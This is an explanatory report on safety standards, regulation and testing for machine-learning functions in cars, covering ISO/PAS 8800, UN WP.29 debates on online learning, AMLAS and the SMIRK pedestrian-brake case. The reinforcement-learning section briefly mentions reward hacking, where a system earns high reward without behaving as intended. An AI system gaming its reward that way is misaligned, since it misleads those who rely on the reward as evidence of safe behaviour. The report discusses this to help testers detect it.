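In TR 5469, ISO and IEC sort AI technology into three classes. Developers can handle Class I entirely with existing safety standards. Those standards cover only part of what Class II needs, so developers must add other design and testing methods. No known set of methods reduces the risk of Class III far enough. A driving network's software libraries can belong to Class I, while its trained model is more likely to belong to Class II or III.

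This let developers argue for trained software without claiming that it was ordinary code. The hardest judgement they still had to make themselves was which class a particular pedestrian detector belonged to.

In December 2024, ISO followed with guidance for road vehicles, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800. It extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their performance limits. One annex analyses where ISO 26262 falls short for machine learning. Developers use its development process to build a safety argument for each project. ISO chose this approach over detailed requirements because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly.

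ISO/PAS 8800 is not a law, but it matters for approval because authorities and testing organisations use such standards as a reference for the state of the art, as Taylor Wessing explains. Its existence doesn't show that any particular network is safe.

### What the standards allow a system to learn in operation

TR 5469 also grades AI by its role in the system. An example table in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition links each role to the kind of learning allowed.

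| Usage level | Role of the AI | Learning allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-relevant system, where it can make automated decisions | Offline only |
| A2 | Works inside a safety-relevant system but makes no automated decisions, for example in diagnostics | Offline only |
| B1 and B2 | Serves only as a tool during development | Offline only |
| C | Sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Offline only |
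| D | Sits outside the safety function and cannot affect it | Offline or online |

A braking network belongs to level A1. The cruise control that learns to follow more closely fits level C, because ISO and IEC's example for that level is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system must act. Voice control can qualify for level D if the developer separates it well enough from the driving software, for instance by running it in a "sandbox", a closed-off area of the computer.

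The table supports the German ethics commission's 2017 advice to decouple self-learning from safety-critical functions, and is stricter in also keeping online learning out of functions with only an indirect effect on safety. However, ISO and IEC present the table as an example, in a report that gives guidance rather than binding requirements.

It is also unclear how the table applies to bounded adaptation. A strict reading of "offline only" rules out any learning in a safety function, yet the same report describes deployed models that estimate their own correction factors. One way to reconcile the two is to treat a correction within tested limits as calibration and a change to the weights as learning. TR 5469 does not make this distinction explicitly, so a developer who relies on it should agree on it with the assessor early.

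ISO/PAS 8800 is less direct about online learning. Neither its introduction nor its scope clause, as reproduced by the British standards body BSI, bans it. ISO notes that the guidance covers uses of AI corresponding to levels A1, A2 and C, which TR 5469 limits to offline learning. But ISO also says the document doesn't explicitly adopt those levels, so the limit doesn't automatically apply.

The structure of ISO/PAS 8800 suits fleet learning much better than online learning. Its clause on operation includes a section called "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment", a sequence that fits separate releases. ISO's earlier draft also had annex sections on modifying AI models and on monitoring changes in the environment. A manufacturer could try to make a safety argument for online learning under ISO/PAS 8800, but it would have to explain when re-validation and re-approval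 happen if the car retrains itself overnight.

Aviation regulators make a similar distinction. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models trained offline but not online learning. Online learning would in some ways be easier to try in aircraft, since professional crews operate them and engineers inspect them regularly. Both regulators still treat it as a separate problem, which suggests that the difficulty does not come only from careless drivers or chaotic roads.

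### The debate in the UN vehicle forum

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) writes international vehicle rules under the UN. Most of its early discussion of AI took place in GRVA, its working party on automated vehicles.

In February 2021, GRVA considered Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021). Russia's expert wanted regulators to treat AI as ordinary software and set no requirements for its design, and also said the performance of AI systems was impossible to verify. The expert from CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, disagreed, citing statistical methods and black-box tests, which examine only inputs and outputs. CLEPA's expert saw a regulatory gap in continuous learning at the level of the Vehicle Identification Number, meaning learning by an individual car.

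These two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. Testers can learn a good deal about a frozen network from black-box and statistical tests, but Russia's pessimism is more plausible for a car that keeps learning after the test.

By September 2022, the expert from OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, had agreed with the motoring federation FIA on online learning and supported approval of new AI versions before deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs. At the same meeting, an expert from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, argued that developers should freeze and test AI software before deploying it. The US expert questioned whether AI needed regulation.

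In May 2023, GRVA discussed *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), a paper by the industry associations CLEPA and OICA. OICA's expert maintained that existing UN regulations still worked for machine learning as manufacturers were then using it. The ITU expert praised the paper for describing good practice in developing, testing, freezing and deploying software, and France's expert welcomed the principle of validating software before freezing it.

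Industry support for a freeze is good evidence that manufacturers could accept one, but weaker evidence that freezing is the safest policy. A freeze suited manufacturers because it let them use machine learning under rules they already knew and gave regulators less reason to write new ones.

The ITU expert went further and advised GRVA to consider a general ban on online learning features in automotive products. The session report records no decision to adopt one. Taken literally, such a ban would cover voice control and perhaps adaptive gearboxes, where the case against online learning is much weaker. A ban limited to functions that can affect safety would fit the argument better.

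The same expert said that updates to map data can make driver assistance and automated driving perform worse, which freezing the weights doesn't prevent. If a new map gives a speed limit of 80 km/h on a road where the limit is 50, a car that relies on it may drive too fast even though its network hasn't changed. A team that freezes a function therefore also has to list the data the function depends on and decide who may change them.

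### From a draft resolution to considerations

GRVA then turned its work into a draft resolution, UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and asked WP.29 what status the text should have. (UNECE is the UN's economic commission for Europe, which hosts the forum.) Germany wanted official status at least for the definitions, while Canada wanted more discussion. In January 2024, GRVA changed "resolution" in the title to "guidance document". Canada and the European Commission still saw no need for WP.29 to endorse it, since it would have to change as the technology did.

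UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (WP.29/1182), which WP.29 adopted in June 2024, recommends that developers validate and assess AI systems before deployment. It also recommends that software updates from AI functions not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes.

The word "significantly" allows for bounded adaptation. A gearbox that adapts only within its tested range arguably never modifies the certified function significantly, but a network that changes its own braking behaviour might do so at any time. The recommendation gives little guidance on cases in between, and an authority cannot enforce it like a regulation because the document contains only considerations.

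Later in 2024, the British transport ministry (DfT) described the practical consequences in *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles*. Several UN regulations, including those on brakes and steering, require a functional safety assessment, but approval authorities had no UN framework for assessing AI within a safety-critical system. Britain proposed a dedicated working group, which the United States at first declined to support without a list of objectives.

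The United States changed its mind in March 2025, when Britain and Germany submitted UNECE's *AI* (2025), which proposed four tasks, including a review of existing standards and guidance on best practice. WP.29 set up the group at that meeting. In June 2026 the group reported in UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026) that its draft was unfinished, and WP.29 extended the group's mandate by a year, as UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. The group's reference document is now due in June 2027.

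A draft on AI in automotive safety systems, apparently from this group, is much more definite than the 2024 considerations. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems do not learn through incremental training in the field. Retraining creates a new version, which the manufacturer must verify, validate and have assessed again before distributing it under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates.

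This wording could describe current practice or set a rule for the future. The first reading fits what manufacturers have told GRVA since 2022. A rule would exclude online learning from regulated safety systems, which is roughly where the argument for a ban is strongest, but still allow it in voice control and cabin temperature. The final document should make clear which meaning the group intends and whether bounded adaptation counts as training.

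### UN Regulation No. 185 and its guidance

WP.29 adopted the text of UN Regulation No. 185 in June 2026, but the regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July. The regulation takes effect six months after that date unless more than one-fifth of them object.

The public record of the regulation and its guidance leaves it unclear whether a system may keep learning after approval. The guidance began as UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), and WP.29 may vote on it in March 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' list of subjects in the November 2026 draft includes the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after deployment, but not online learning. A manufacturer should not take the omission as permission, because each car must still match the approved type.

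Further rules may come in the second phase of work on automated driving, which the responsible group is planning for 2026 to 2028. In October 2026, Japan proposed that regulators look at end-to-end systems. Japan is concerned that people can see little of how such a system decides, that its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. All three problems would be worse if the model also kept learning.

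### What the EU's AI Act adds

Under Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape the data that the system learns from next. For example, a self-learning car that slows down whenever it is unsure about a junction will collect mostly slow crossings of that junction. It may then come to treat slow driving there as normal, even where it holds up traffic or encourages risky overtaking.

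Under Article 43, a high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn, however, changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. This is close to a legal form of bounded adaptation, since an assessor can approve a range of changes once and the system can then change within that range.

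This rule does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, though car makers would find it attractive. Article 2 exempts products under the EU's vehicle regulations from most of the Act. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's core requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Those requirements include Article 15, so the new rules could include a duty to control feedback loops. The Commission does not have to do the same for the exception for changes fixed in advance, because that exception is in Article 43, which is not one of the core requirements.

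In February 2026, Taylor Wessing found that no vehicle rules yet implemented the Act's requirements. A few weeks later, the European Commission amended its approval rules for fully automated vehicles through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, so manufacturers need to check the amended text.

A manufacturer that wants a function to adapt within limits can still borrow the method in Article 43 by documenting the permitted range, testing all of it and asking the authority to approve the vehicle type on that basis. The authority can refuse, and any change outside the range may require a revised or extended approval if it affects the vehicle's approved characteristics.

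## Setting requirements for a learned function and for its training data

A team that freezes a function between releases has to write down what the function must do, so that testers can verify it. But teams use neural networks mainly for tasks that nobody can specify in full. The requirement to "detect all pedestrians", for example, is unclear. A stricter definition, such as an upright shape between 1 and 2 metres tall with two legs, would exclude toddlers and people in long coats and include some statues.

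Training avoids this problem by replacing the definition with examples. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) warn that this leaves a "semantic gap" between what people want from a component and what its written requirements capture. Leaving the requirements implicit in the data may be convenient, but the data contain few examples of dangerous events, the cases that matter most, because these events are rare.

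A team can still verify a network without defining "pedestrian". It can state how often the network must agree with careful human labellers, at what distances and in which conditions. The requirement must then include both the rate of agreement and a description of the test data, since the rate means little if the data are poor.

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that much of the difficulty comes from the open world in which cars drive, where developers of hand-written software can't foresee every situation either. Neural networks add to the difficulty because people can't interpret their weights and a slight change in the input can greatly change the output. Testers therefore depend more on data than they would with ordinary code.

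### Operating conditions and hazards

Setting requirements starts with the operational design domain (ODD), because a detection rate can only be interpreted alongside the conditions in which it applies. SMIRK, an emergency brake for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator, has an unusually small ODD. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published its code, data and safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They limited SMIRK to rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. They chose these ideal conditions to keep a complete safety case manageable.

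The team then analyses hazards by asking how the function could fail and what would follow. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the person may well die, although the driver can still brake. If it brakes for something that isn't a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking, the result can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. Reducing one hazard tends to increase the other, since a network that reports pedestrians on weaker evidence will miss fewer people but cause more ghost braking for objects such as traffic cones.

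ISO 26262, the standard for faults, turns such judgements into a grade. Engineers rate the severity of the harm from S1 to S3, the exposure to the situation from E1 to E4, and controllability from C1 (easy to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible). Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, reproduce the resulting table, which follows a simple pattern:

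S + E + C = 7 → ASIL A, 8 → B, 9 → C, 10 → D

ASIL stands for automotive safety integrity level, and D is the strictest. A lower total gives the grade QM (quality management), which has no special safety requirements.

A QM grade can be misleading for a learned function. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm give the example of a hands-off steering assistant meant only for motorways. The car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, but the software mistakes the road for the motorway, and the driver accepts its offer to let go of the wheel. They rate this S2, E2 and C2, a total of 6, so the function gets a QM grade. Yet the car might leave its lane and hit another vehicle, even though no part of it is broken.

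ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind. It requires a further assessment of the remaining risk if severity and controllability are both rated above zero. The team must state what risk it will accept, for example no more than a competent human driver would cause, and set test targets that could show whether the function stays within that limit.

ISO/PAS 8800 becomes relevant when engineers trace the risk to a trained component. The three standards deal with different causes of the same accident.

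| Standard | Cause it addresses | Example for a pedestrian brake | What the team produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults | A camera connection fails | A risk grade and protection against the fault |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficient performance without a fault | A working system misses someone in low sun | Conditions that trigger the hazard, and limits on the remaining risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Weaknesses in a trained component | The training images include too few people in low sun | Requirements for the model, each linked to requirements for the data |

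ISO/PAS 8800 still leaves a gap between the second and third rows. Nolte and colleagues point out that it assumes a team has already analysed the safety of the whole vehicle, but gives no method for deriving a figure such as a detection rate from that analysis.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, gives developers a sequence of steps for bridging this gap. The method's creators apply it to an imaginary stop-sign detector in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025).

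1. **Scope.** The team describes the vehicle, its surroundings and the component's role, and then gives the component its share of the safety requirements. Within 80 metres, the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of camera frames. It must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, and it may report a sign that doesn't exist in fewer than 1% of frames.
2. **Model requirements.** Engineers translate these into quantities they can measure on a network. They need requirements for performance and for robustness, meaning that the network must still perform well when conditions such as fog or glare change.
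3. **Data.** The team specifies what the data must contain, collects them and checks them.
4. **Training.** Developers train candidate models, record the reasons for their choices, and test the candidates on internal test data. If several pass, they choose the one with the best balance between missed and imaginary signs.
5. **Verification.** People who did not develop the model test it on data that the developers have never used.
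6. **Deployment.** Engineers repeat the tests on the car's own computer, where a compressed version of the network may perform worse, and plan how to monitor the assumptions they have made.

Each stage also produces part of a written safety argument, and a failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

The figure of 95% per frame shows why stage 1 has to consider the whole vehicle. If misses were independent, the chance of missing a sign in five consecutive frames would be

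0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

or about one in three million. But misses are not independent, because the fog that hides a sign in one frame usually hides it in the next. In the worst case, a detector could meet the 95% requirement by finding 95 signs in every frame and never finding the other five.

The limit on false sign detections also depends on the rest of the car. At 10 frames per second, a 1% error rate would produce a false stop sign about every ten seconds. A component with this error rate is acceptable only if the planning software waits until the sign has been detected in several frames before braking.

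In stage 2, Paterson and colleagues combine the requirements into one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The score reflects missed signs, false reports and how well the predicted boxes fit. They say the team must show that a model that meets this threshold also meets the limits from stage 1. This may be the hardest step in the method, and they list the choice of precise metrics as an open question.

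A requirement with exact figures can also contradict itself. For the hands-off assistant, Abbaspour and colleagues propose that the software correctly judge whether the car is inside its ODD at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false judgement in ten hours. They also propose that it calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If each calculation counts as a judgement, the software makes at least 180,000 judgements in ten hours, so the 99% target allows at least 1,800 false ones, while the other limit allows only one. Nobody can test the requirement until it defines what counts as one judgement.

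AMLAS covers only the learned component. It assumes the safety requirements for the whole vehicle are correct, so a team could follow all six stages and still build on an incomplete hazard analysis. Published applications in cars, medicine and aerospace suggest that engineers can use the method, but they are not evidence that it prevents accidents.

### From requirements to data

AMLAS groups data requirements under four headings. *Relevance* means the data resemble what the component will encounter in use. *Completeness* means they cover the full range of conditions, and *balance* means they contain enough examples of each kind. *Accuracy* mostly means the labels are correct.

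In the stop-sign example, the images must resemble those from the car's camera and show signs found on British roads. The available images come from Germany, so somebody has to remove any that show irrelevant signs. Labellers must draw each box around the whole sign, including any part hidden behind a branch.

Completeness is the most demanding of the four. Paterson and colleagues list four levels of rain, four of fog, four kinds of glare, three light levels, three degrees of obstruction and three of damage to the sign. They want samples for every viable combination, and there are up to

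4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

Ten images of each would mean 17,280 images of stop signs alone, many of them in weather that people rarely photograph. In the example, the team has too few images with heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones. These make up the number, but artificial rain may not affect a network in the same way as real rain.

The team needs three separate data sets. Developers train and adjust the model on development data and compare candidate models on internal test data. They never see the verification data, because choosing between models by their verification results would fit the model to the test. The verification data should contain a disproportionate number of difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog at dusk.

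If video frames are split at random, a network could do well on one frame simply because it trained on an almost identical one taken a tenth of a second apart. When Borg and colleagues divided SMIRK's development data into a part for training and a part for adjusting the model, they kept all frames from one sequence together. They also used different human figures in each of the three main collections.

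### SMIRK's requirements and results

SMIRK combines a radar with a camera. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within 4 seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an anomaly filter compares that part of the image with the training data and rejects the detection if the difference is too large. The car brakes only if the detection also passes a plausibility check.

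Borg and colleagues produced all the data in the simulator. Its eight human figures were six adults in various clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. Each figure appeared in 616 scenarios that varied its speed, direction and distance from the car, making 4,928 scenarios in all. Another 100 scenarios showed simple shapes such as cones and cubes, for which the car should not brake. The network trained on images of two men and a woman, plus some of cylinders and empty roads. The verification data contained a different woman, the boy, the construction worker, cubes and pyramids.

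A detection counted as correct if the box that the network drew overlapped well enough with the true one:

IoU = area of overlap ÷ total area covered by the two boxes ≥ 0.5

IoU stands for intersection over union. If the network draws a box around only the upper 40% of a person, the IoU is 0.4, and the image counts as a false detection even though braking would be right. Borg and colleagues found that newcomers to the project had trouble with this, and recommend training everyone who has to interpret such figures.

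Engineers who had not developed the model then tested it on 208,884 verification images.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

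The network alone produced too many false detections. The filter solved this by rejecting all the cubes and pyramids. But it also rejected some people, and misses within 50 metres rose from 165 images to 2,927.

With the filter on, the system missed about 2% of the pedestrians within 80 metres, and the misses came in clusters. If they had been independent, about 0.4% of five-frame runs would have contained two or more misses, but the actual share was roughly six times as high. A requirement must cover sequences of frames, rather than single frames, to catch this clustering.

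Borg and colleagues also tested the complete system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two encounters, a pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had hardly slowed down when it hit them. No detector could have prevented that crash, which is a reason to set requirements for the vehicle as well as for the network.

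SMIRK's developers report several limits to their work. They have not systematically studied how the safety case would carry over to a real car, and they write that SMIRK must never be used in one. The simulated roads contain almost nothing except what the scripts put there, so the network's training included few harmless objects that it should ignore. Every human figure has the same radar signature. The anomaly filter was so unreliable for objects less than 10 metres away that the developers switched it off for them. SMIRK also had more trouble detecting people at the edge of the image, and with the filter on it missed 226 of about 1,030.

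### Missing conditions and uneven error rates

Across all distances, the filter increased misses of the construction worker from 54 images to 2,600, but misses of the woman only from 74 to 87. The filter had learned what was normal from three people in ordinary clothes, so it probably treated the worker's appearance as an anomaly.

The requirement allowed SMIRK to miss 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and SMIRK missed 3.2% on average. But the three pedestrian figures took part in identical scenarios, so each accounts for about a third of the images. The published counts therefore imply that SMIRK missed the construction worker in 8 to 9% of the images within 50 metres, which is above the limit. The average hides this failure, which matters because road workers spend their days beside moving traffic. A team can catch such failures by applying the limit to each group separately.

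SMIRK's data had to include every type of pedestrian in the ODD. The full dataset did, but the training portion contained no construction workers or children. Holding them back made the verification more informative because it exposed the weakness. The natural next step would be to add workers to the training data and verify the system again with new figures.

SMIRK also missed the child more often than the adults. Without the filter and across all distances, the network failed to detect the boy in 6.1% of the images that showed him, compared with 0.1% for the two adults. Most of these misses occurred more than 80 metres away, outside the range of the requirements. Borg and colleagues attribute them to the few pixels a distant child occupies. Size is a plausible explanation, but the network had also never trained on a child, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. Within 50 metres,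 and with the filter on, the miss rate for the boy was 0.81%, well within the limit. The experiment used one simulated boy on an empty road, so its results are weak evidence of how often detectors in real cars miss children.

The 80-metre boundary also leaves a gap. A car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in 4 seconds, which is within the boundary. But if a pedestrian runs towards the car at 15 km/h, the radar will raise the alarm at 94 metres, where the performance requirements don't apply and the network is worst at detecting children. The gap is probably harmless at this speed on a dry road, because the car could still stop in time, but it might not be at higher speeds or on ice.

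Unbalanced data cause similar problems outside driving. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model for predicting acute kidney injury. Men made up 93.6% of its training data, although doctors would use it for women as well. A dataset can have equal numbers of sick and healthy patients and still be unbalanced by sex. For a pedestrian detector, the team has to decide in advance which features to count, such as age, skin colour, clothing, and the use of a wheelchair or pram.

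### Wrong labels

A wrong label affects both training and testing. If labellers overlook a half-hidden child, the network learns to ignore the child, and the test counts the missed detection as correct. More testing on the same labels would not reveal the error.

Some labels also depend on judgement. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which researchers first used the majority vote of three specialists as the right answer, and later had the specialists discuss their disagreements and agree on an answer. The same model then made 30% fewer errors, so some of the errors first attributed to the model were due to the labels.

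Labelling rules should therefore be as specific as the requirement they support. If a detector must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, labellers need to know which point on the body counts as the person's position. Hawkins and colleagues suggest the part of the body closest to the road. SMIRK avoided most of these problems because the simulator provided each figure's exact position, which a team working with real video doesn't have.

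### Requirements that follow the results

A team under pressure may adjust a requirement until the system passes. This need not be dishonest, since engineers often learn during development that a limit was unrealistic. But if they choose the limit after seeing the results, passing the test is no longer evidence of safety.

SMIRK's documentation shows how hard it can be to spot a mismatch between a requirement and the limit used to test it. The written requirement is that 99% of five-frame runs contain no more than one miss, so at most 1% may contain two or more. Borg and colleagues report the results against a limit of 3% and conclude that SMIRK passes with 2.3%, but it fails the 1% limit in the specification. They don't explain the difference, which may be a simple slip. An assessor who read only the results would not notice it.

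A limit is better justified if it is derived from the hazard, in this case by working out how many frames the system can miss before it brakes too late. SMIRK's required detection rate of 93% comes instead from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, and Borg and colleagues then checked in simulation that it was adequate. They also based the ODD's list of pedestrians on the human figures available in the simulator, so all the children are boys and all the road workers are men.

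In the stop-sign example, the data must contain equal numbers of every sign in the British highway code. Warning signs for some animals are rare, so the team merges them into one class, which restores the balance. Merging them is reasonable if the car should respond to deer and wild horses in the same way, but the team has to show that it should.

A practical safeguard is to record each limit and the reason for it before running any verification tests. If the team later relaxes a limit, it should justify the change from the hazard analysis and test again on new data. Tightening a limit is less of a problem. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend comparing the measured risk with the accepted risk and making the requirements stricter until the system stays within the accepted level.

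### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning system learns from its own trials, so there may be no labelled dataset to write requirements for. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt AMLAS to this case in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* and call the result AMLAS-RL.

The largest change is in stage 3, where three plans replace the three collections of data. A training plan names the simulator and the situations the system will practise. An internal test plan describes how the developers will check the result, and an independent team writes a verification plan that the developers don't see. The four data headings still apply, but mostly to the simulator. For instance, it has to reproduce real vehicle dynamics accurately, and the training has to include dangerous situations often enough.

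Developers must also record the reward function, the formula for calculating rewards. A system can earn a high reward without behaving as intended, which is called reward hacking, so a high reward is not evidence of safety. Testers therefore need to measure the behaviour itself over whole sequences of actions.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated delivery vehicle. It had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. In 500 random trials, it succeeded 60.8% of the time, averaged 15.5 steps in unsafe zones and collided in 5.4% of trials. The verification team then ran 250 trials that began close to the obstacle, where random starting positions had rarely put the vehicle. Success fell to 57.6% and the time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed two of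 its three requirements.

Even the passing results don't firmly establish that the vehicle meets its requirements. With 500 trials, a success rate of 60.8% could easily come from a vehicle whose true rate is 58%. An average of 15.5 steps doesn't show that the vehicle stayed below 20 on every mission, as the requirement is worded. The example illustrates the method well, but a team also has to decide whether a limit applies to the average or to each case.

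### End-to-end systems

A team can set a required detection rate for SMIRK because its network outputs pedestrian detections, which can be compared with the labels. An end-to-end system may have no such output.

Using a learned component hardly changes the hazard analysis, which concerns what the vehicle does, but it changes how the team divides the vehicle's requirements among components. Imrie and colleagues found that the more control a learned component has, the more its requirements overlap with those of the whole system. In their delivery vehicle, where one network controlled everything, the two sets were identical. For an end-to-end car, a perception requirement such as "detect 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres" would have to become a vehicle requirement such as "stop at least 1 metre short of a pedestrian who steps into the road, whenever braking makes this possible".

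Such a requirement is closer to what people care about, and it avoids the difficult step of translating vehicle safety into detection rates. But evidence for it is harder to collect. SMIRK's verification data contain 1,848 scenarios with people, which provided more than 200,000 images to check. If the testers could judge only whether the car stopped, they would get one result per scenario instead of about 110. They would also learn less from a failure, because they couldn't see whether the system had overlooked the pedestrian or misjudged the distance.

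Developers can recover some of this information by training the model to report pedestrians as an extra output. Testers can then set a required detection rate for that output, and a low measured rate would be a clear warning. A high rate is weaker evidence than it would be in SMIRK, because the part of the model that chooses the path may not use the reported detections.

Data requirements matter more in an end-to-end system, and they must cover different things. When a network learns to drive from recordings of people, their driving replaces the labels. If many of the recorded drivers pass cyclists at a distance of 80 centimetres, the network will learn to do the same, however sharp the images are. The team therefore needs rules for which driving to accept, such as excluding every pass closer than 1.5 metres. It also needs enough recordings of drivers recovering from mistakes, which careful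 drivers seldom provide.

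## Testing the trained neural network itself

Once training is over, the network's weights are fixed and the team can run it on any input. The most thorough test would try every possible input, but there are too many. ALVINN, an early lane-keeping network, took images of 960 pixels. If each pixel can have 256 brightness values, there are 256⁹⁶⁰ possible images, a number with 2,312 digits. An airbag trigger with 30 sensor values would have 10³⁰ possible inputs even if each value had only ten settings. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 30 trillion years.

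Most of those ALVINN images would be meaningless noise that a tester could skip, but nobody can list the ones that matter because nobody has a precise description of the images a camera can produce. Testers therefore have to rely on samples, and the network may behave unexpectedly on images outside them. Otte (2013), in *Safe and Interpretable Machine Learning*, argued that safety-related control needs models that are correct for all possible inputs, not only for the available data.

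### Otte's four countermeasures

Otte's four countermeasures make a learned function easier to check, and each gives up some of its capability.

One approach is to split the problem into submodels with only a few inputs each. Nusser, Otte and colleagues combined such submodels in *Learning Verifiable Ensembles for Classification Problems with High Safety Requirements* so that experts could understand what each had learned. An engineer can plot a two-input submodel as a map and look for areas where the output makes no physical sense. Thirty airbag sensors form 435 pairs, which is a manageable number of maps. However, two-input submodels can miss a pattern that appears only when three readings are combined, and two pixels of a camera image are not enough to recognise a pedestrian.

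Another way to test the network is to compare it with a reference solution that engineers can analyse. In an example from Wäschle and colleagues, a conventional algorithm sets how much pressure is allowed on a clutch and whether it may close at all, and the learned part looks for the most comfortable way to close it. The learned part can't use a solution the algorithm forbids, even if it is better. They doubt that this would work for path planning, because there are too many ways to plan a path, and the network and the reference may both be right even if they pass a parked van differently.

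Developers can also limit the values of inputs, outputs and internal variables, for instance to the ranges in the training data. A limit may depend on another variable, such as a maximum steering angle that falls with speed. That limit prevents a wild swerve on a motorway, but may also prevent a swerve needed to avoid a fallen tree. Limits on single inputs are of little use for images, since every pixel of a bizarre picture can have a normal brightness.

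Otte's remaining countermeasure limits how fast values may change. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second can brake at 8 m/s², but its software may increase the braking by only 5 m/s² each second. The car needs about 40 metres to stop, compared with 25 metres if it could brake fully at once. The limit smooths out false alarms, but it adds about 15 metres to the stopping distance in a real emergency.

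For a network that drives from camera images, limits on values and rates are most useful at the output, which may be only a steering angle and a brake command. These limits don't show whether the network has recognised what is in the images.

### Altered images and misleading inputs

In a robustness test, a tester takes an image that the network handles correctly and changes it in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) uses brightness changes, rotation, shifts and motion blur. The tester can increase each change in steps and record when the network no longer meets its requirement. Someone has to check that the original label still applies, because even a person may be unable to see a pedestrian in a very dark image.

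Images from another country can be a harder test than blurred images. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a classifier trained on German traffic signs. It correctly classified 96.5% of German test images, 88.2% of Belgian ones and 81.5% of Chinese ones, even after the researchers removed sign types missing from the German data. The error rate on Chinese signs was about five times the German rate. These figures don't separate the effect of different signs from the effect of different photographs.

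Testers can also search deliberately for the most damaging change. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss L. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise L:

new image = clip( old image + α · sign(slope of L at old image) )

α is a small step, and "clip" keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. The attack repeats this many times from different starting points. With ε = 1/255, which is one brightness level on the usual scale, people would not notice the difference.

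A successful attack proves that the network fails somewhere within the permitted range. The exact pattern of pixels may never occur on a road by chance, but the failure shows how little margin the network has. An unsuccessful attack is much weaker evidence. In the 2026 competition, one set of 60 problems included failures designed to be hard for such attacks to find. A simple tool using this kind of attack found none of them, while the overall winner found failures in 45 of the problems.

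Comparing results between companies is difficult too. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) found that public data sets exist for very few safety-critical applications.

### Confidence and error rates

Most detectors attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each detection. The planning software may brake hard for a pedestrian reported at 0.95 but only slow down at 0.6, so these numbers need to match how often the detector is right. A detector is *calibrated* if about 80% of its detections with a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

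To check this, testers sort the detections into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (group size ÷ total) · | accuracy − average confidence |

Suppose a detector reports 10,000 pedestrians. For 8,000 of them the average confidence is 0.95, but only 90% are correct. For the other 2,000 it is 0.60, and 50% are correct. The error is

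0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06

so the detector overstates its confidence by 6 percentage points on average. Developers often correct this by dividing the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into confidences. They choose the constant on development data and must check the result on data they haven't used.

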